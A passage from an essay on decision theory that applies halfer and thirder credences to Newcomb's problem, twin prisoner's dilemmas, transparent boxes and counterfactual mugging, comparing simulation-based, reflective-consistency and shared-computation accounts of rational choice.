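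Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking gives her no evidence about the result. Thirders answer 1/3 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Elga defended the thirders' answer in 2000, and Lewis replied for the halfers in 2001.

A halfer has credence 1/2 in tails and divides it equally between being the copy and being the original, so the credence in being the copy is s = 1/4. A thirder gives equal credence to being the original after heads, the original after tails and the copy after tails, so s = 1/3. The causal advantage of one-boxing is 250,000 − 750 = 249,250 for a halfer and about 332,667 for a thirder, so both should take one box.

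### Why thirding gives the right threshold

Halfers and thirders can disagree about the boxes if the predictor is less accurate. Let k be the probability that the predictor runs a copy, and suppose that it otherwise fills the closed box at random. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of R requires k = 2R − 1.

There is always one original, and on average there are k copies. Under thirding, your credence that you are the copy is therefore k/(1 + k), and one-boxing is better whenever

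k/(1 + k) × 1,000,000 > 1/(1 + k) × 1,000.

This simplifies to k > 0.001, or R > 0.5005, the same accuracy at which one-boxing becomes the best advance policy. Under halfing, s is k/2, which exceeds 1/1001 only if k is above about 0.002. A halfer who follows CDT therefore takes one box only if R is above about 0.5010.

The gap is tiny because the closed box is worth so much more than the open one. It is wider if the open box holds $500,000. A thirder should then take one box when R is above 0.75, which again matches the best advance policy, but a halfer should do so only when R is above about 0.83. Against a predictor who is right 80% of the time, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $700,000, so the halfer's policy of taking both boxes costs her $100,000 on average.

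Thirding works because a thirder weights each situation by how many choosers she expects to be in it. Her causal advantage from one-boxing is

[(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000] / (1 + k).

The part in square brackets is the difference in advance payoff between the two policies, and 1 + k is the expected number of choosers. Since 1 + k is positive, dividing by it can't change which policy ranks higher.

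Conitzer proved a more general result in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). It covers *additive* games, in which Beauty's total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from her choices at each waking. In these games, a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest expected payoff as judged in advance. Newcomb's problem with a single copy has this structure, because the copy's choice decides whether the original gets the million and the original's choice decides whether she gets the thousand.

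A halfer who follows CDT can also accept bets that are certain to lose her money. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of such bets, known as a Dutch book. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty can bet $15 at even odds that the coin will land tails, and that at each waking she can bet $10 at even odds that it landed heads. All these bets seem fair to a halfer, so she would accept them for a tiny bonus. After heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. After tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Apart from the bonuses, she is $5 worse off either way.

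*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing against this argument by giving up CDT. A halfer who follows EDT treats accepting a bet now as a sign that she also accepts it at any other waking, so she expects to lose $20 after tails and refuses. EDT also gives her the right threshold in Newcomb's problem. If she expects the copy to do as she does, her evidential values for the two acts equal the advance payoffs, and she takes one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

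This defence of halfing doesn't help the simulation account, which is supposed to give causal decision theorists a reason to take one box. Someone who accepts EDT already has a reason to take one box, so she doesn't need to wonder whether she is the copy. A halfer who keeps CDT should still take one box at the usual stakes unless the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, but her choices won't always match the best policy to adopt in advance.

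### A twin who acts like three simulations

Cooper and colleagues also apply the method to a person who isn't running simulations. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, and she faces the choice twice. If she defects on either occasion, it counts as defecting. Dorothea's payoffs, which depend on how long she will spend in prison, are:

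| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorothea cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Dorothea defects** | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea may leave her choice partly to chance, cooperating with probability p. She thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive, and that on each occasion Theodora will cooperate with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

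Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so each time with a probability of only 5/6.

A predictor could produce the same probabilities by running three simulations of Dorothea. At least two of them cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³. Suppose the predictor copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. It then cooperates with probability

1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³),

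which is F(p). Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora ran three simulations of her at each awakening. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so as a thirder she gives a credence of 6/7 to being simulated.

She then uses CDT to compare the two acts:

- If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does.
- If she is a simulation, her choice changes the majority only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Changing it in favour of cooperating raises Theodora's probability of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. This gains Dorothea 3 if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p).

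The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This depends on p, so what she should do depends on what she expects to do. Cooper and colleagues count a policy as one that CDT allows if, once she expects to follow it, she can't do better by acting differently on this occasion. Three policies meet this condition:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff, judged in advance |
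|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The best advance policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and the worst is to do so with a probability of about 0.36. CDT also allows Dorothea to defect every time because, as in the three-simulation lottery, one simulation can't change the majority if all the others defect.

CDT can allow the worst policy because the advantage of cooperating is exactly one seventh of the rate at which the advance payoff rises as p increases. That rate is zero both at the best policy, where the payoff stops rising, and at the worst, where it stops falling. If Dorothea settles on either policy, she has no reason to prefer one act to the other. The worst policy is unstable, though, because a slight shift in her inclination toward either act makes that act the better one.

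### What Cooper and colleagues prove

The same test applies to every problem that they can model with simulations. CDT allows a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would increase the advance payoff at a positive rate. The best advance policy always passes this test, since no change can improve on it, but worse policies may pass as well. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, if all the choosers are exact copies, CDT with thirding always allows the best advance policy. Jessica Taylor similarly shows in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* that CDT with thirding always allows the best policy but may also allow worse ones.

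Someone who reasons about policies in advance would compare Dorothea's three options and choose the one worth 2.19. On the simulation account, each of the seven Dorotheas decides only what to do herself, given what she expects the others to do. If she expects them all to defect, she can't make them all switch to the better policy. So CDT permits her to follow the best advance policy but doesn't require it.

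In other problems, no fixed number of simulations reproduces the dependence exactly. Cooper and colleagues give a second version of the twins, in which Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. She thinks that each time Theodora will cooperate with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). A finite set of simulations can only produce a polynomial, which is a sum of terms such as p² and p³ multiplied by constants, and this square root isn't one. But if the dependence is *continuous*, meaning it has no sudden jumps, Dorothea can approximate it as closely as she likes by imagining more simulations. As the approximation improves, some policies that CDT allows come closer and closer to the best advance policies.

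If the dependence also has a slope at every point, a method that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding works without simulations. Dorothea gives credence to *being* Theodora, weighted by how strongly Theodora's choice responds to hers, and CDT again allows the best advance policy.

All of this assumes that the choosers randomise independently of each other and that the dependence is continuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that without continuity, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief works in every case. In their example, someone gives you a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was *any* chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100.

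The best advance policy is never to drink. But suppose you expect to follow it. If you are the person holding the bottle, the wine is safe, so you would gain 1 by drinking. If you are inside the predictor's forecast, your choice makes no difference, because the person holding the bottle won't drink anyway. Drinking therefore looks better, so CDT doesn't allow that policy.

The poisoner never poisons the wine if your probability of drinking it is zero, and always does if the probability is any higher. A predictor couldn't do this by watching a few simulations of you, since someone who drinks one time in a billion would almost always abstain in them. It would have to examine how you make decisions. If you one-box because you follow the policy that is best to adopt in advance, you should not drink the wine, but the possibility that you are a simulation doesn't justify abstaining.

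### Are the simulations a belief or a way of calculating?

If a predictor has really copied you, your credence that you are the copy is a belief about the world, and you can give evidence for it. Dorothea has no such evidence. She knows that her sister Theodora is a person in a cell, not a computer running three models of Dorothea. She arrives at her credence of 6/7 by looking for a set of simulations that would produce the right formula.

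She could have imagined a different number of simulations. If she imagines that Theodora runs four each time and ignores one, the formula and the policies that CDT allows stay the same, but her credence that she is simulated rises from 6/7 to 8/9. In the version with the square root, Cooper and colleagues use two methods, which give Dorothea credences of 2/3 and 5/6 that she is in Theodora's position. Both methods allow her to cooperate, which is the best advance policy. But 2/3 and 5/6 couldn't both be correct estimates of how likely she is to be someone else.

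One of their methods even lets the number of imagined simulations depend on the policy that Dorothea expects to follow. This causes no mathematical problem, but it is a strange thing to believe about what is happening in the next cell. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that *justify* good policies. But for a causal decision theorist, justification usually runs the other way, from her evidence to her beliefs to what she should do.

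They could appeal to their earlier suggestion that you should perhaps identify with anything that behaves as you do. That suggestion is more plausible for an exact copy than for Theodora, who hesitates when Dorothea doesn't, and it wouldn't settle how many simulations Dorothea should count. So in cases like this one, the simulations seem to be a way of calculating. They show that CDT can *fit* the best advance policy in a wide range of problems, but a two-boxer who is sure that nobody has simulated her can accept every theorem and still take both boxes.

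### Four cases compared

The table below uses the version of the simulation account that requires a real chance that you are a conscious copy. The reflective-consistency account's advice depends on what you would have chosen when you could first change your way of deciding, judging that change by what it would cause. The shared-computation account's advice depends on which policy would be the best output for your decision function. Each predictor forecasts ordinary choosers very accurately.

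| | Simulation account | Reflective-consistency account | Shared-computation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The predictor works through your reasoning without creating a mind** | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| **The predictor simulates you in full, from a scan made before you could change how you decide** | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| **The copy has a visible mark, and you don't** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
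| **You can see the million, and the predictor simulated you seeing it** | One box | One box | One box |

#### No mind in the model

Suppose the predictor examined you last week, long after you had decided how to approach problems like this, and made her prediction using only notes on paper. You can't be the notes, so the simulation account gives you no reason to leave the thousand behind. The other two accounts do, because your way of deciding influenced the notes and the notes contain the same reasoning you use.

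#### An early scan

The simulation and reflective-consistency accounts swap verdicts when the predictor scans you on Sunday and you can't rewrite yourself until Monday. As in the earlier case of a Sunday examination, rewriting yourself comes too late to affect the prediction, so you should remain a two-boxer if you are sure you are the original.

On the simulation account, the date of the scan doesn't matter. The predictor starts from Sunday's data and runs the copy through a simulated Monday, including her decision whether to rewrite herself. When you stand in front of the boxes on Wednesday, you may be that copy, in which case your choice determines what goes into the real closed box. You should still take one box for the same reason as before, with the same advantage of $499,500 if s is 1/2.

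This works only if the copy has gone through Monday. If the predictor put Sunday's copy straight in front of the boxes, the copy would not remember Monday, so anyone who did would know she was the original.

You can also combine the two accounts. On Monday, a causal decision theorist may already be the copy, and if she is, rewriting herself as a one-boxer will cause the predictor to fill the box. So if she takes the possibility of simulation seriously, she should rewrite herself even though the scan is a day old. Reflective consistency alone would not give her this reason.

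Drescher thinks the date should make no difference even without a copy. In comments on LessWrong, he wrote that someone who chooses one box can expect a better outcome even if the predictor took its snapshot before she was born. Like the two-boxers, he argued that cultivating a disposition doesn't give you a reason to act on it later, unless doing so removes the later choice. This is a serious objection to the causal reflective-consistency account because it comes from someone who favours one-boxing. Drescher would replace the appeal to Monday with a different view of what your choice brings about.

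#### Marked copies

Suppose the predictor puts a red star on the copy's hand, and every chooser knows that the copy has a star and the original doesn't. A policy can now give different instructions for the two situations:

- If you always take one box, the original gets $1,000,000.
- If you always take both boxes, she gets $1,000.
- If you take one box with a star and both without, she gets $1,001,000.
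- If you take both boxes with a star and one without, she gets nothing.

The best advance policy is to take one box if you have a star and both if you don't. The simulation and shared-computation accounts give the same advice, as they do for Neal's copy who notices that her room isn't real. All three accounts therefore recommend two boxes for the original, who gets $1,001,000 because the predictor's copies are too easy to recognise.

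The accounts again give different advice if the choosers don't respond to the mark. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can see which one she is, so she can't think she may be the other. A causal decision theorist should therefore defect. But the twins may reason just as alike as they would in matching shoes, and if their choices are still correlated, cooperating remains the best policy to adopt in advance.

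If a selfish twin in blue shoes chose the rule "cooperate in red shoes and defect in blue", the twin in red shoes, reasoning in the same way, would choose the reverse rule, and both would defect. This kind of rule works for the boxes because the copy wants the original to have the money, but selfish twins have opposed interests. So a mark separates the choosers only if it gives them a reason to act differently that they can both accept.

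#### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see what is in both boxes before you choose. Suppose someone would take both boxes if she saw the million, and only the large box if she saw that it was empty. If the rules require the predictor to forecast what she will actually do, it will be wrong whether it fills the large box or leaves it empty.

Drescher's rules avoid this. The predictor simulates the chooser seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and it puts the money in the real box only if the simulated chooser takes just that box. The awkward chooser takes both boxes in the simulation, so she finds the real large box empty. She then takes only that box and gets nothing. This is consistent with the rules, because the predictor was predicting only what she would do if she saw the money.

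Seeing the million doesn't show that you are the original chooser, because the simulated chooser sees it too. If you knew you were the original, the million would be yours and leaving the thousand would only cost you money.

Suppose you are someone who takes only the large box when it is full. The original and the copy then both see the million, so s is 1/2. If you are the copy and take both boxes, the original will find an empty large box and leave with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If you are the original, you gain $1,000 by taking both. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore (1/2) × $999,000 − (1/2) × $1,000 = $499,000.

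If instead you are someone who takes both boxes when the large one is full, the real large box is empty, so only the copy ever sees the million. When you see it, you should therefore be sure that you are the copy, and taking one box would gain $1,000,000 for the original. So under CDT you can't consistently plan to take both boxes when you see the million.

If you see an *empty* large box, you know you are the original, since the copy never sees one, so you should take the thousand. Drescher agrees, and the best advance policy also includes taking it, because what you would do with an empty box has no effect on the forecast. All three accounts therefore give the same advice whether the large box is full or empty, as long as the forecast comes from a conscious simulation.

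The accounts give different advice when the predictor doesn't use a conscious simulation. Suppose a predictor works out on paper what you would do if you saw the million, and then you see it. The simulation account implies that you should take both boxes, because you are certainly the original and not a simulation. The reflective-consistency account implies that you should leave the thousand, provided that you could have shaped your way of deciding before the forecast. You can already see the million and nobody can take it away, so a one-boxer can't justify leaving the thousand by saying that it improves her chances.

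On the shared-computation account you should leave it too, but Drescher raised a difficulty about how to reach this verdict in *updateless* decision theory (UDT). UDT is a form of the account on which you follow the policy that looks best given your original beliefs, before you have observed anything. To apply it, you write out the problem like a computer program, with your decision function wherever something depends on it. Drescher pointed out that you could write the predictor's simulation as a separate function that happens to give the same answer as yours, and you would then conclude that you should take both boxes. He agreed that this is the wrong way to write the program, but thought that defenders of UDT still had to explain why.

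### Counterfactual mugging

In the cases so far, a one-boxer who isn't a copy has the million or can hope that it is there. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case without that hope. In LessWrong's current version, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. The predictor tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Should you pay?

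The predictor will never give you anything in return, and you won't meet it again. Nesov also specifies that you first heard of the game after the toss, so you had no chance to commit yourself beforehand. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, you should refuse under both CDT and EDT. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes you to receive the prize nor gives you any reason to expect it.

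*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a causal decision theorist should pay if the predictor uses simulation. The post raises the prize to $1,000,000 and assumes that the predictor runs a copy only when the coin lands heads. The copy believes that it landed tails, because the predictor needs to know what you would do in that case. So there are two ways in which you could find yourself being asked for $100:

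- The coin landed tails and you are the original. If you pay, you lose $100.
- The coin landed heads and you are the copy. If you pay, the original gets $1,000,000.

The coin is fair, and exactly one chooser hears the request however it lands. Halfers and thirders can therefore agree that s is 1/2. The causal advantage of paying is

(1/2) × 1,000,000 − (1/2) × 100 = 499,950.

Paying is also the best advance policy. Before the toss, being someone who pays has a 1/2 chance of gaining you $1,000,000 and a 1/2 chance of costing you $100, so it is worth $499,950 more than being someone who refuses. This advance figure equals the causal one, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is twice the causal one, because both choosers exist and choose there, while here only one chooser exists for each way the coin can land.

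If the predictor also runs a copy after tails, a thirder assigns credence 1/3 to being each of the three choosers who might hear the request. The copy's choice after tails has no effect, so the advantage of paying is (1/3) × $1,000,000 − (1/3) × $100 = $333,300. With the original prize of $10,000 and a copy only after heads, the advantage is $4,950.

As with the boxes, the copy must care whether the original gets the money. Your credence s that you are the copy can be small; with a prize of $1,000,000, it only has to exceed about one in 10,000. On the simulation account, you pay because the coin may really have landed heads, so you aren't knowingly giving up money for the sake of something that didn't happen.

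But the simulation account can also permit a bad bargain. Suppose the predictor asks for $150 after tails and offers a prize of only $100 after heads. Nobody would want to be someone who pays, since on average it costs $25. Now let the predictor run two copies after heads and award the prize only if both pay. A thirder has a credence of 2/3 that she is one of the copies. If she expects every chooser to pay, then as a copy she would lose the original the $100 by refusing. The causal advantage of paying is

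(2/3) × 100 − (1/3) × 150 ≈ 16.67.

So CDT allows her to pay, even though she would have done better by being someone who refuses. It also allows her to refuse, because if she expects the other copy to refuse, paying can't win the prize. As in Dorothea's problem, the prize depends on two choices together, so the game isn't additive and reasoning as one chooser among several doesn't guarantee the best policy. Someone who compares the two policies in advance will refuse.

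If the predictor creates no mind, you know that the coin landed tails, and on the simulation account you should keep your $100. On the reflective-consistency account, the answer depends on timing, as it does with the boxes. You should pay if, before the forecast, you could have adopted a general rule of paying, but not if you first think of such a rule when the predictor is already asking for the money.

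Defenders of the shared-computation account disagree among themselves. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the answer is undefined under timeless decision theory, but under UDT you should pay, because your decision influences what happens after both heads and tails. Someone who chooses a policy for both results has a reason to pay, while someone who asks which output would be best only after accepting that the coin landed tails has none.

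Drescher had similarly argued that you should leave the thousand even in a version of Newcomb's problem where the large box is empty. He notes that paying is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation is true, because both results then occur in different branches of the world and someone very like you does receive the prize. Nesov excludes this by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches. With that stipulation and no copy, paying the $100 benefits no one, and the only reason left to pay is that doing so belongs to a policy you would have chosen before you knew how the coin had landed.
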